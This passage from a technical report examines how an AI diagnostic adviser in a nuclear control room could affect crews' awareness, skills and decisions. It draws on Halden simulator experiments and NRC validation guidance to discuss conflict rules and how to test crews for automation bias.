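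The awareness measure is also a problem. After each scenario, operators judged whether each of eight plant readings had been important. As Wickens and colleagues point out, someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators might also have answered correctly from general knowledge, or because they had worked out the fault by the end. Freezing the scenario midway to question operators would have been a better check, though it would have disrupted the crew. The statistical result was borderline too (*p* = 0.05).

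The study also had only eight crews. Suppose, hypothetically, that crews mishandle a failure 10% of the time without automation and 30% of the time with it. With eight crews in each condition, there is about a 24% chance that the crews with automation would mishandle no more failures than the crews without it. The Halden researchers used a more sensitive design than this, since they measured times and scores and compared each crew with itself. But a nonsignificant result from eight crews still can't rule out a loss that a regulator would care about.

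The crews also met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so they may have expected it by the second one. They had none of the many competing tasks that would draw them away from the procedure in the first minutes of a real transient. Wickens and colleagues add that the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures, and that the operators' complaints deserved more weight. The last point seems right, since experienced operators may notice that they are losing track of the plant before it shows up in their response times.

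Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspected that any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. The meta-analysis already included experiments with air traffic controllers and military personnel that had also shown no significant loss of awareness. But one of these had only six participants and another had three in each condition, so they have the same weakness as the Halden experiment.

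Both sides have at times claimed a little too much. The meta-analysis provides evidence of the tendency among novices doing simplified tasks. The Halden work shows that the tendency isn't strong enough to appear in every realistic setting, but it doesn't show that licensed operators are free of it. A reviewer could reasonably refuse an applicant who cited either one as proof about an AI adviser.

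### Does it help to show what the automation is doing?

If operators lose track of the plant because they can't see what the automation is doing, displaying its activity should help. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) separates two meanings of "transparent" that designers confuse. Operators *see into* automation when they can observe its goals, activities and limits, and they *see through* it when it works so smoothly that they hardly notice it.

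They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about the second kind. Boeing designed an automatic function to push the aircraft's nose down without drawing the pilots' attention. When a faulty sensor triggered it, the pilots had to counteract a function they barely knew existed. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

Skraaning and Jamieson tested the opposite approach at Halden, showing operators what the automation was doing. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, they conclude that this may be a powerful way to offset the harm done by hidden automation at the level of individual plant components. For example, a controller might open a valve to make up for a leak without notifying the operators. The water level would look normal, and only the valve's position would reveal the leak.

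But they caution against assuming the same benefit for agent-oriented automation, meaning software that behaves more like a separate member of the team. An adviser that explains its diagnosis in sentences is closer to this kind of software than to a valve controller. Because it has no hidden actions to reveal, the display would have to show its reasoning. Showing why software rates a tube leak as the most likely cause is harder than showing that a valve is 40% open.

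Evidence from other fields doesn't settle the question. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the most ambitious model for making automation transparent, which US military researchers developed for decision aids. More information improved task performance and trust in some tests but not in others. One experiment found small gains in situation awareness, and a later one found none. Designers had also interpreted the model differently, so two displays supposedly at the same level of transparency could contain different information.

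In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues studied people who used a decision aid to control uncrewed vehicles. Greater transparency helped them use the aid more accurately, but letting them choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting. The NRC guideline that lets operators choose the level of detail in an explanation may keep the screen uncluttered, but a designer shouldn't count on that choice to improve decisions. A review of the nuclear field, *automation trustworthiness and transparency in nuclear power*, finds that existing methods for improving transparency are specific to the settings in which researchers tested them, so an applicant would need results from its own display.

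### Workload and newer experiments

The NRC studies operators' workload through the Human Performance Test Facility, a research program it runs with the University of Central Florida. Researchers used a simplified reactor simulator to compare three basic tasks: checking a reading once, watching a reading for changes, and operating a control. They combined questionnaires with measurements such as heart and brain activity. The NRC describes the methods and results in a research letter, RIL 2022-11.

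Watching for changes tended to be the most demanding of the three jobs, so an adviser that shared it might help. However, many participants were students, and the experiments compared tasks and interfaces. None appears to have tested diagnostic advice. Lower workload would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the adviser was helping or that the operator had stopped thinking about the plant.

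The formaldehyde-plant experiment by Maria Chiara Leva and colleagues, in *Managing the unexpected*, is closer to the example adviser. The researchers gave four groups increasing levels of support. The first group saw every alarm and used paper procedures. The second had the less critical alarms filtered out, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI adviser.

The participants dealt with a failed pressure control, a lost nitrogen supply and a reactor that began to overheat while many alarms went off. In the last scenario, they had to hold off a shutdown until the 18th minute, when a field operator was supposed to have repaired the cooling. The researchers used the simulator's records to measure reaction times and to track which procedures and plant screens each person opened and how people handled alarms. Real plants could collect such data every day without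 eye trackers.

Those records need careful interpretation, because someone who opens six screens may be building up a picture of the plant or may be lost. In all three scenarios, plant equipment failed but the adviser did not, which leaves the same gap as at Halden. The experiment can show whether AI support helps people respond to alarms, but not how well they would cope if that support stopped.

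*A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a set-up for comparing degrees of automation, which may provide better nuclear data as advanced reactors approach deployment.

### Should an adviser that never acts have the same effect?

Operators probably lose track of the plant less with an adviser than with automation that acts, because an adviser leaves them more to do. Such automation moves valves and starts pumps without anyone in the control room deciding to. Operators using the example adviser still make every change themselves, so they know what they have done to the plant. They also read instruments as they work through the procedure.

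Recovering from the failure of an adviser should also be easier than recovering from the failure of automatic control, because the operators already have the controls and lose only the adviser's diagnosis. When automatic control fails, someone has to take over a moving process at once, perhaps after hours of only watching it. Losing the adviser would matter most before a reactor trip, when the crew needs a diagnosis to choose a procedure.

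The adviser could harm the crew's understanding just as much. One explanation for the lumberjack effect is that people remember and understand better what they have produced themselves, so choosing an action keeps them aware of why it was needed. If that is right, working out a diagnosis should have a similar benefit, and an adviser would remove that benefit even though it doesn't operate any equipment. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested with licensed crews.

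A crew in this position could do well on only half of an awareness test. The operators might know the water level in steam generator B because they had just read it, but have no idea what the level would be doing if the leak were somewhere else. To find out whether its adviser weakens awareness, a licensee should therefore ask mainly about causes and what will happen next, and should do so after correct diagnoses too. Questions about current readings would probably make the adviser look safer than it is.

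### What happens to diagnostic skill over years?

A single simulator session can't show whether operators slowly forget how to diagnose faults. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* describes how, for decades, operators have built their expertise by working analog controls, interpreting local indicators and noticing cues such as vibration and sound. Operators who do less of this could plausibly become less expert, but that history doesn't measure any decline. No published study seems to have followed licensed nuclear operators before and after years of using a diagnostic adviser.

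The closest evidence comes from aviation and medicine. In a 2014 study led by a NASA researcher, 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, including keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. The researchers suggested that pilots might keep those skills if they stayed actively engaged while supervising the automation. This pattern is worrying for a nuclear plant because diagnosis is mental work, and operators whose diagnostic skills had weakened could still appear fully competent if they handled the controls well.

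A more direct example came from Poland in 2025. Doctors at four centers had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The difference is large for a period of months, but this was not a randomized trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

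Reactor operators get less diagnostic practice on the job than these doctors do. A doctor may do several colonoscopies in a day, so a new tool quickly changes most of the doctor's experience. Serious plant faults are rare. If a plant had 12 faults a year that needed a diagnosis, and six crews shared the shifts, each crew would diagnose about two a year. So most of an operator's diagnostic practice has to come from the simulator, with or without an adviser in the control room.

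That gives the licensee more control over skill loss than a hospital or an airline has. Instructors could leave the adviser off in half of the diagnostic scenarios, and experienced operators would keep much of the practice they get now. If the adviser were on in every scenario, even a veteran might go years without diagnosing a fault alone. Newly licensed operators would have no earlier skill to lose, so comparing their scores from year to year would show no decline. To see the effect, the plant would have to compare them with operators who qualified before the adviser arrived, using the same faults with the adviser switched off.

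## What happens when the adviser, the procedure and the crew disagree?

The supervisor, the licensed senior operator who directs the crew, decides what to do. An AI adviser has no authority over the crew. After a reactor trip, the crew follows the emergency procedure unless the supervisor has good reason to depart from it.

That settles who decides, but not how long the decision takes. In a simulator experiment, 14 licensed crews took about 11 minutes longer on average to isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube when a second fault hid the radiation signals. Those crews had no AI adviser and disagreed only with the procedure, the instruments and each other.

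### The Halden tube-rupture experiment

The Halden Reactor Project ran the experiment in the fall of 2006. Researchers then used the results to test methods of human reliability analysis, which estimate how likely people are to make errors in an accident. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) describes the crews, who all came from one plant outside the United States, where the emergency procedures follow the Westinghouse guidelines. Each crew had a shift supervisor, a reactor operator who read the procedures and an assistant who carried out most of the actions. The crews practiced tube ruptures twice a year and had about eight hours of preparation on Halden's screen-based simulator.

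Every crew handled two versions of the accident. In the plain version, the rupture set off radiation alarms almost at once. In the masked version, a large steam line break happened at nearly the same time as the rupture. Valves closed automatically to isolate the steam lines, and the researchers disabled the remaining radiation readings on the steam side.

The complete times come from a second volume with the same title, Bye, Lois and colleagues' *International HRA Empirical Study* (2011).

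| | Plain rupture | Masked rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to isolate the generator | About 16 minutes | About 27 minutes |
| Fastest and slowest crew | 10:23 and 21:52 | 19:59 and 45:27 |
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Crews over the limit | 2 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Time from opening the first emergency procedure to entering the tube-rupture procedure | 7 minutes | Almost 21 minutes |
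| Time to isolate the generator after that | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Level in the damaged generator when crews reached the cooldown step | 15% to 75% | 73% to 100% |

The researchers counted only one of the two slow crews in the plain version as failing, because the other had correctly started with a procedure for small leaks. Every crew eventually isolated the right generator. The limits reflected how quickly trainers expected crews to act, so exceeding a limit did not mean the core was in danger.

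Nearly all the extra time in the masked version went into diagnosis.

### The masked rupture, minute by minute

The plant and crew behavior below come from the Halden experiment. The times are typical ones, counted from the tube rupture. The adviser and everything on its screen are invented. Its developers trained it on steam line breaks and on tube ruptures, but never on both at once.

At minute 0, a steam line breaks, a tube ruptures in steam generator 1, and the reactor trips automatically. The crew sees the steam pressure drop and opens E-0, the procedure for every trip. The adviser displays "steam line break, 91%" and suggests E-2, the procedure for isolating a generator with a broken steam line. This diagnosis is correct but misses the tube rupture. The reactor operator reads E-0 aloud, and only the supervisor can approve leaving it. The delay does little harm so far, since the crew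 has to make the first checks in E-0 anyway.

At minute 2 or 3, the crew checks whether the steam lines need isolating and finds them already closed. This is an important clue because monitors on a closed steam line can't detect radiation from a ruptured tube. Lois and colleagues report that most, and perhaps all, of the crews missed this connection. Designers could program an adviser to mark the radiation readings as invalid whenever the steam line valves close, but the example adviser treats the readings as normal.

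At minute 9 or 10, the crew reaches step 19 and checks for radiation in the steam lines, the equipment that draws air out of the condenser, and samples from the generators. In the plain version, all 14 crews went from this step to E-3, the tube-rupture procedure. In the masked version there is usually no radiation to find, and a crew that follows the step as written continues with E-0. The adviser now displays "steam line break, 93%" while reactor water is filling generator 1. The procedure and the adviser seem to confirm each other, but both depend on the same missing radiation signal.

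At minute 12, the crew reaches step 21 and decides whether to stop the emergency cooling water. The level in generator 1 is now clearly rising above the levels in the other two. The crew also has to judge whether the reactor pressure is stable or falling. At Halden, the pressure was often just starting to fall, but several crews attributed this to cooling and treated the pressure as stable.

Six crews therefore turned to the procedure for stopping the cooling water. Two of them got to E-3 by using its foldout page, which lists conditions to watch throughout the procedure and directs a crew to E-3 if a steam generator's level is rising uncontrollably. The other four went back to E-0 first. If the example adviser were displayed on the wall, an operator who suspected a rupture would have to disagree with step 19, the adviser and perhaps the supervisor. The supervisor could still approve going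 to E-3 because of the level, and most of the Halden crews went there without a procedure step that clearly directed them to.

*Minutes 12 to 19.* Isolating the generator takes about six minutes, so the crew has to enter E-3 by minute 19 to finish within the 25-minute limit. That leaves seven minutes after step 21 to settle the disagreement. If the crew started E-0 again, which is a natural response to confusion, and the second pass took as long as the first, they would reach step 19 at minute 21 and finish isolating the generator at minute 27.

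At minute 25, half the crews had isolated the steam generator, and the others were still letting reactor water into it. If the generator fills completely, the pressure can open a relief valve and release radioactive material outside, or the water can damage the steam line. At about minute 28, when the average crew reached the step for cooling the reactor down, six of the 14 crews had a full generator.

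One slow crew decided early that it had a break on the steam side and interpreted later readings to fit, attributing the high generator level to a broken feedwater pipe. It took 32 minutes to isolate the generator. The fastest crew shut off all feedwater to see whether that was causing the rise, and isolated the generator in just under 20 minutes. Given how often people in experiments accept wrong advice, a screen showing "steam line break, 93%" would probably have encouraged the slow crew's mistake. Displaying "level in generator 1 still rising with feedwater shut" instead could have led more crews to the right answer.

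### What does each rule give up?

A licensee could adopt one of three simple rules before the adviser goes into service: the procedure always prevails, the adviser's screen goes blank after a reactor trip, or the crew must make an independent check before acting on disputed advice. The drawbacks of each rule depend on the kind of conflict.

| Conflict | Procedure prevails | Screen goes blank after a trip | Independent check |
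|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser against procedure | Crew loses good advice when a step misses the fault | Crew loses all advice during the emergency | Uses time and one person's attention |
| Adviser against instruments or alarms | The step may rely on the same failed instrument | Crew loses a possible warning about the instrument | Needs a reading from a different kind of sensor |
| Adviser against a crew member | No help if each side proposes an approved procedure | Crew loses support for an operator who is right | Delays an operator who is right |
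| Adviser changes its diagnosis | Crew may ignore an early correction | Crew never sees the correction | Crew repeats the check after each change |

#### Adviser against procedure

Letting the procedure prevail is the easiest rule to teach and inspect. It would have worked for every crew in the plain rupture, but it could have made matters worse in the masked one. Bye and colleagues describe crews who noticed the rising level but carried on with the procedure because the radiation checks in step 19 gave the expected results. The operators who stuck to the procedure most literally followed a step against their own understanding, and even waited for the plant to get worse until it met a written condition. An earlier simulator study of US crews found similar problems with the same type of procedure.

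The Halden crews also seemed to have no training in what to do when their own conclusion conflicted with the procedure. A strict rule would give them an answer, but sometimes the wrong one. Blanking the screen would have protected them from the example adviser, which missed the rupture. But because the reactor tripped at minute 0, it would also have kept them from ever seeing the diagnosis of a better adviser that had taken the level into account.

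A combined rule seems better. The crew follows the procedure, and any disagreement with the adviser leads to one specific check that the designers chose in advance. For a suspected steam line break, the crew could check whether any steam generator keeps filling with its feedwater shut. That check would help whichever side was wrong. It would also have exposed the rupture when the adviser and step 19 agreed, so the crew should make it before ruling out a rupture, even when there is no dispute.

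Adaptive computerized procedures, which Fernandes, Bisio and Bye examined in 2024, would complicate any rule that the procedure prevails. If software selects which steps to show based on the plant's state, a wrong diagnosis could also determine which steps the crew sees. Following the procedure would then mean little more than following the software, unless the crew could also open the full approved procedure and see which steps the software had left out.

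#### Adviser against instruments or alarms

The Halden researchers also tested a misleading instrument. Late in the masked version, crews opened a relief valve on the pressurizer to lower the reactor pressure, then closed it. The researchers made the valve leak slightly. For seven crews, the display correctly showed the valve as still open. All seven closed the backup valve within five minutes, taking 50 seconds on average.

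For the other seven crews, the display showed the valve as closed, like the panel light that misled the operators at Three Mile Island. None closed the backup valve within the five-minute limit. One crew took just under six minutes, three took between 18 and 33, and three never closed it, although two of those recognized a leak and moved toward a suitable procedure. The limit was harsh, because the pressure gave little sign of a leak in the first five minutes, but the difference between the groups still shows how much one valve indication can matter.

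An adviser that used the valve signal as an input might have made the same mistake. One that gave more weight to readings from the tank that collects the leaking coolant could have warned the crew that the display was wrong. Under a rule that instruments always prevail, the crew would have to ignore that warning. A rule that the adviser always prevails would be worse, because any error by the adviser could then make a working instrument look faulty.

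The amount of checking should depend on the action. Closing a backup valve is quick and easy to reverse, so a crew could reasonably do it on a well-founded suspicion, provided the procedure allowed it. Stopping the emergency cooling water is far more serious, as the accident at Three Mile Island showed. Before doing that, the supervisor should want agreement between readings that don't share a sensor, and should not count the AI's advice as an additional reading if it was calculated from one of them.

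#### Adviser against a crew member

In one Halden crew, the supervisor favored the procedure for stopping the cooling water, while the reactor operator correctly suggested the tube-rupture procedure. The crew held long meetings without a clear structure and took almost 29 minutes to isolate the generator. If a screen had shown "steam line break, 93%", the supervisor might have counted it as a second opinion, even though it would have been based on the same lack of radiation that made the supervisor doubt a tube rupture.

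The rule that the procedure prevails doesn't settle this disagreement, because each person was proposing an approved procedure. The wrong choice didn't always cause a long delay. In another crew, the supervisor chose to stop the cooling water but then read the foldout page and found the condition for going to E-3, and the crew finished in about 22 minutes.

The Halden crews' home plant taught supervisors to let others speak first in meetings, to avoid influencing them. The adviser's suggestion could likewise come last. According to Lois and colleagues, such meetings are not standard at US plants. A shorter version might suit a US crew better. Whoever disagrees would name the reading needed to settle the matter, and a different person would read it aloud. The supervisor would then decide, and the crew would move on.

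That would also protect a quiet operator who agrees with the adviser, because the crew would be discussing a water level rather than whether to believe the adviser.

#### An adviser that changes its diagnosis

In the masked rupture, a good adviser should change its diagnosis, because the steam line break dominates the first few minutes and the evidence for a rupture builds up as generator 1 fills. The risk is that the display switches back and forth between the two. If it shows "steam line break, 52%" at one update and "tube rupture, 51%" at the next, the evidence has hardly changed, but a crew that followed the top line would switch from E-2 to E-3 and perhaps back again.

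Designers could keep the old diagnosis on display until the new one had led by 20 percentage points for a minute. That would stop the switching, but it would use at least one of the seven minutes available after step 21. If the two faults need different procedures, it would be better to display both as unresolved, along with the reading that would tell them apart.

A change in the adviser's advice needs more attention if the crew has already acted. Once the crew has entered E-2, the operators may have stopped looking at the adviser, so the screen should alert them, show the reading that caused the change and leave the current procedure open. The supervisor can then check the entry conditions for E-3 before switching. If the procedure always prevailed, the crew might finish E-2 first while the steam generator kept filling.

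### When can a crew depart from the license?

In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows a licensee to take reasonable action that departs from a license condition or a technical specification, but only if the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety and no action within the license that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. The licensee must then notify the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at most.

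If a rising water level led the crew in the masked rupture to enter E-3, they would not normally need this permission, because E-3 is another approved procedure and the plant's own rules cover how to choose it. The permission would matter if, for example, the adviser recommended switching off equipment that the technical specifications required to stay in service. A high confidence figure from the adviser would not meet the rule's conditions. The supervisor would still have to judge whether the danger was immediate and whether a permitted action would work as well.

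An adviser could affect that second judgment. If it showed a permitted alternative that the crew had not thought of, the alternative would arguably have become apparent, and the crew could no longer rely on 50.54(x). If it showed only its top recommendation, it might lead the crew to break a license condition unnecessarily. Designers should have the software mark any suggestion that conflicts with the technical specifications and show the best option that doesn't. It is an open question how the NRC would treat an AI's suggestions when judging what had been "apparent" to a crew.

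### When the adviser fails partway through

The crew also needs a rule for what to do if it loses the adviser during an event. The closest NRC guidance is NUREG/CR-7264, *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, which covers partial and complete failures of digital equipment. It came out in December 2025, but a draft dates from 2010, and the NRC added the resulting guidelines to NUREG-0700 in 2020.

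The draft report *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces* (O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi, 2010) defines degradation as anything from a minor loss of function to a complete failure. O'Hara and colleagues found that such problems are common in plants with digital systems and can trip the reactor or make equipment operate unexpectedly. A deteriorating sensor can also falsely indicate a plant disturbance. Operators have to notice the failure and then switch to a backup, and industry groups had already asked for practical criteria for when to do so.

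If the adviser fails, the crew can fall back on its own instruments and procedures, but noticing the failure can be harder. If the screen goes blank at minute 10 of the masked rupture, the crew carries on with E-0. If it freezes at minute 8, before the water levels have clearly separated, it could still show "steam line break, 93%" at minute 15. An operator might think the software had accounted for the rising level and ruled out a rupture. The display should therefore remove an old diagnosis rather than leave it up with a small time stamp. The crew would no longer see the earlier reasoning, but the software could keep it in a separate record.

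A partial failure could be even more misleading. Suppose the adviser loses only the level reading for generator 1. The rest of its data are current, so the time stamp looks normal. But the missing reading was the main evidence against a simple steam line break, so losing it could raise the displayed confidence in that diagnosis from 70% to 90%. A general notice such as "one input unavailable" would not explain this. The screen should show that the missing reading could change the diagnosis and prompt an operator to read the level from the panel.

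A steam generator's level can also rise without a ruptured tube. O'Hara and colleagues examined failures of a digital feedwater control system, and a failed controller of this kind could overfill a steam generator. The fastest Halden crew's test, shutting off the feedwater and watching the level, would help distinguish a failed controller from a ruptured tube.

Sometimes a person will need to switch off the adviser. The supervisor might do so after finding a bad input, or the shift technical advisor might recommend it. Someone should announce this aloud, and the crew should review any decision based on the advice, because they could otherwise keep following the adviser's last suggestion after the screen is off. For example, if the crew had entered procedure E-2 because of the adviser, an operator would check the entry conditions again.

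The licensee should also decide in advance whether a crew may restart the adviser during the same event. If a classifier restarts at minute 20, when the reactor has tripped and is cooling, it would have no readings from the first few minutes, which may have been the best evidence of what went wrong. Leaving it off would avoid a confident answer based on only part of the event, but the crew would then lack its help later, when a leaking relief valve might be hard to recognize. Until the developers have tested restarts in the middle of simulated accidents, leaving it off until the plant is stable is safer.

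## What can simulator tests with crews prove?

Before adopting rules like these, a licensee could test them with crews on a simulator. A dozen runs can expose a confusing screen or show that crews are able to catch a wrong diagnosis, but they can't show that crews will nearly always catch one. If 12 crews each met one wrong diagnosis and all rejected it, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 22%.

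The NRC calls the final round of such tests integrated system validation, because crews use the equipment, software and procedures together. This validation is hard to judge in a review. Five experts ranked it first among 11 topics, based on its importance to reviews and how soon reviewers needed guidance, according to a paper from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021).

### Verification comes before validation

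Verification doesn't require a crew. The applicant lists the alarms, displays and controls involved in the test scenarios and compares the list with what operators need according to the task analysis. A missing reading, a reading shown too coarsely for the task, and a display that operators don't need for any task all count as human engineering discrepancies. The applicant then checks each item against human-factors guidelines, and an item passes only if every instance of it complies.

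For the example adviser, verification could establish that the screen marks failed sensors, but whether a busy crew notices the mark is a question for validation. The NRC wants applicants to resolve all significant discrepancies found in verification before they begin validation with crews.

The NRC calls for validation of a change to an existing control room when the change may alter operators' tasks, make them more demanding, or affect other displays and procedures in ways that could degrade performance. An applicant may be able to skip validation if the change will probably have little effect on workload or errors. That would be hard to show for an AI adviser that takes over part of the diagnosis.

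### What the NRC expects of a crew test

The applicant first samples operating conditions. The sample should include normal operation, failed instruments, transients and accidents, along with important human actions and sudden changes in workload. The applicant should design some scenarios to provoke errors, so that testers can see whether crews recover. For a modification, the applicant can limit the sample to tasks the change affects.

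The NRC warns against filling the sample with scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or likely to go well. An applicant that tested the adviser only on large tube ruptures with every sensor working would make this mistake. Each scenario also needs a detailed script, including the tester's replies when an operator phones someone elsewhere in the plant, so that every crew faces the same event.

The simulator should match the plant's layout, behavior and timing. A training simulator that complies with ANSI/ANS-3.5 can satisfy most of these criteria. Tests of an AI adviser should also use the model version intended for the plant and give it data with the plant's delays, noise and errors from worn sensors.

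Licensed operators should take part in the tests, not engineers or instructors. The applicant should leave out anyone who helped design the system or joined an earlier evaluation, and should not pick its best crews. Training should continue until performance levels off, but crews should not practice on the test scenarios. The people running the test should not have worked on the design.

The measures cover the plant's behavior, the crew's main tasks, the effort of operating the interface, situation awareness, workload and physical matters such as whether people can read the screen. Before testing, the applicant decides which measures are pass/fail and which only help explain the results. A pass mark can come from an engineering requirement (such as a time limit), performance with an existing system, experience with many earlier systems, or expert judgment.

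When analyzing the results, the applicant checks whether related measures agree and allows for crews varying more in real operation than in the test. Someone who did not do the original analysis should verify it. Every missed criterion becomes a human engineering discrepancy, and the applicant should resolve any that come from a pass/fail measure before accepting the design.

### A test of the example adviser

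NUREG-0711 has no test specifically for an AI adviser. The test below applies its general criteria to the example screen, using 12 crews. Few plants have that many, so the crews would probably have to come from two or more plants with the same control-room design.

Each crew first handles four events in the existing control room: a tube leak, a stuck-open relief valve, a small feedwater leak, and a tube leak combined with a stuck valve. After training on the adviser, the crew completes five more runs.

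| Condition | Plant event | What the adviser displays | What the testers want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Tube leak | "Tube leak", promptly | Does the crew save time, and does it still check? |
| Wrong advice | Stuck-open relief valve | "Tube leak, 87%" | Does the crew reject it before acting on it? |
| Late advice | Tube leak | "Tube leak", several minutes late | Does the crew wait for it? |
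| No advice | Small feedwater leak | Nothing | Does the crew notice as soon as it did without the adviser? |
| Fault absent from training | Tube leak and stuck valve together | Whatever the software produces | Does the crew find both faults? |

The nine runs per crew make 108 in all. The second version of each event would differ in details, such as which steam generator leaks, so that crews couldn't rely on remembering the answer. Doing the unassisted runs first gives crews practice before they use the adviser, which would make the adviser look better than it is. A few extra crews could run both sets without the adviser to show how much practice alone helps.

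The wrong diagnosis should be one the software produced by itself in earlier testing. If the testers invented one, it might be too easy to spot. They might also simulate working sensors when the software would have made that error only because of a bad reading, which could mislead the crew too.

The testers would also need to add perhaps 20 short runs with minor faults and correct advice, because a crew that saw mostly failures would soon stop trusting the screen. The NRC asks applicants to vary the order of scenarios between crews, but here the applicant would have reason to always put the wrong advice before the other failures, because only the first failure tests a crew that has not yet seen the adviser fail.

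The licensee should set the pass criteria before the tests. For example, every crew would have to finish within the time limit with a margin, and wrong advice could not lead any crew to take a harmful action that was hard to reverse. Crews would also have to do no worse when the adviser gave no advice than they did in the existing control room.

### Automation bias behind a successful outcome

Suppose two crews face a stuck-open relief valve in the simulator while the screen shows the wrong diagnosis, a steam generator tube leak. Both close the backup valve at minute 12, within a 15-minute limit. The first crew checked the steam-side radiation, rejected the tube leak at minute 4 and spent the rest of the time confirming the real fault. The second crew opened the tube-leak procedure and began isolating a healthy steam generator. It changed course only when an alarm sounded on the tank that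 collects leakage from the relief valve. Both crews pass on plant performance, but if the relief valve had leaked less, the alarm might have come too late for the second crew.

Testers could tell them apart by recording the first action that makes sense only if the adviser is right, how long the crew stays on the wrong path, and whether its own check, a procedure step, an alarm or an automatic action brought it back. The NRC already wants applicants to note actions that depart from the expected tasks and use them to identify errors of commission.

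Testers could ask each operator privately for a diagnosis before and after the advice appears, which would show who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. They could also stop the run and ask for the value of the deciding reading, as Manzey and colleagues did with students, to find out who had looked at it without taking it in. Higgins and colleagues wanted awareness measures for adaptive automation to cover the automation's own status, so testers could also ask whether the adviser's data were current. All these questions prompt operators to think about the diagnosis, which could reduce the bias, so testers could ask them in only half the crews and compare the results.

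Runs in which the AI gives correct advice need the same attention. A crew that accepts a correct diagnosis without checking it will succeed every time, and the only sign of a problem will be the skipped checks. When the advice comes late, the sign would be that the crew makes its first diagnostic check later than it did in the existing control room.

### Crews who expect a planted error

Operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and they know that people are watching. The NRC warns that being watched may lead participants to try to excel or to work out what the testers want. A crew that has just finished training on the adviser's weaknesses will be especially alert to them, but may be much less careful after eight months of correct suggestions in the plant.

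The second life-support experiment gives some idea of how much this could matter. Of the students who had seen the adviser fail, 5% accepted a later wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% of the others. If crews behaved like the first group during the test, there would be about a 54% chance that all 12 rejected the wrong advice. The licensee could then have a perfect test result even if crews later behaved like the second group in the plant and one in five accepted wrong advice.

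A better test would take place months after installation, in an ordinary training session, without telling crews that the adviser was being studied. Operators should know that instructors sometimes make it fail, but not when. The licensee could compare the results with those from the original validation to see how much less careful crews had become. Even this test would probably make crews look more careful than they are in the control room, because they would still know they were in a simulator.

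Installing the adviser before running that test carries some risk. The licensee could reduce that risk by first letting crews use the adviser only in simulator training for several months, with nearly all its advice correct, and then planting the error. NUREG-0711 doesn't call for a trial of this kind, but a reviewer could reasonably ask how the licensee had dealt with crews' expectations.

### How many crews would be enough?

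If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Statisticians call this the 95% upper confidence bound.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
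|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Twelve clean trials would also be likely if crews almost never failed, and they can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 15%. They would count strongly against a rate as high as the 43% acceptance rate in the first life-support experiment, but would narrowly fail to rule out the 20% in the second. One failure in the 12 trials would raise the bound to about 34%.

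Getting to 59 trials is harder than it looks. A plant with six crews could give each of them ten wrong-advice scenarios and report 60 trials, but runs by the same crew tend to resemble one another. A common approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *m* is the number of runs per crew and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, an invented value, the 60 runs would be worth about 21 independent trials. The bound would then be about 13%, not 5%.

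Repeated runs with the same crew also measure something different, because the crew is on its guard after the first wrong diagnosis. The licensee can test each crew's response to a first wrong diagnosis only once. If each of the 94 US reactors had six crews, a test with 299 crews would need more than half the crews in the country.

These bounds apply only to the kind of scenario tested. Test designers choose scenarios deliberately rather than sampling at random from the events that could occur at the plant. Twelve good results with a stuck relief valve would be little evidence of how well crews would handle a steam line break that hides a tube rupture.

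### Can margins and other evidence make up for a small sample?

Human-factors specialists can reasonably reply to these numbers that validation was never meant to estimate a failure rate from scratch. The NRC asks for the "statistical and logical bases" for concluding that performance will be acceptable, and the logical basis can draw on task analysis, verification and earlier tests. Idaho National Laboratory outlines how plants modernizing their control rooms can apply verification and validation throughout design, not just at the end, so a team may already have watched crews use three prototypes by the final test.

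The reply is even stronger when the team measures times instead of only counting failures. Suppose 12 crews handle a tube rupture in 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, against a limit of 30. If crews' times follow a normal distribution, standard tables for a sample of 12 give 95% confidence that 99% of crews will finish within

20 + 3.75 × 2 = 27.5 minutes

So the same 12 runs that put only a 22% bound on the failure rate now seem to put it below 1%.

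The calculation depends on the assumed distribution of crew times. Wrong advice could split crews into two groups, with most rejecting it and finishing in about 20 minutes and a few accepting it and taking 40. If one crew in ten were in the slow group, there would be a 28% chance that a test of 12 crews would include no slow ones. The measured times would then be close together, and the calculation would be wrong. Differences in diagnosis also spread out the crews' times in Halden's masked rupture.

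The testers could measure the margin directly by starting each run with the wrong procedure already open, as if the crew had taken over from colleagues who believed the adviser, and timing the recovery. If all 12 crews recovered within 26 of the 30 minutes, how often crews accept the wrong diagnosis would matter less. Every run would also provide data on recovery, whereas a run that begins with the advice provides none if the crew rejects it at once.

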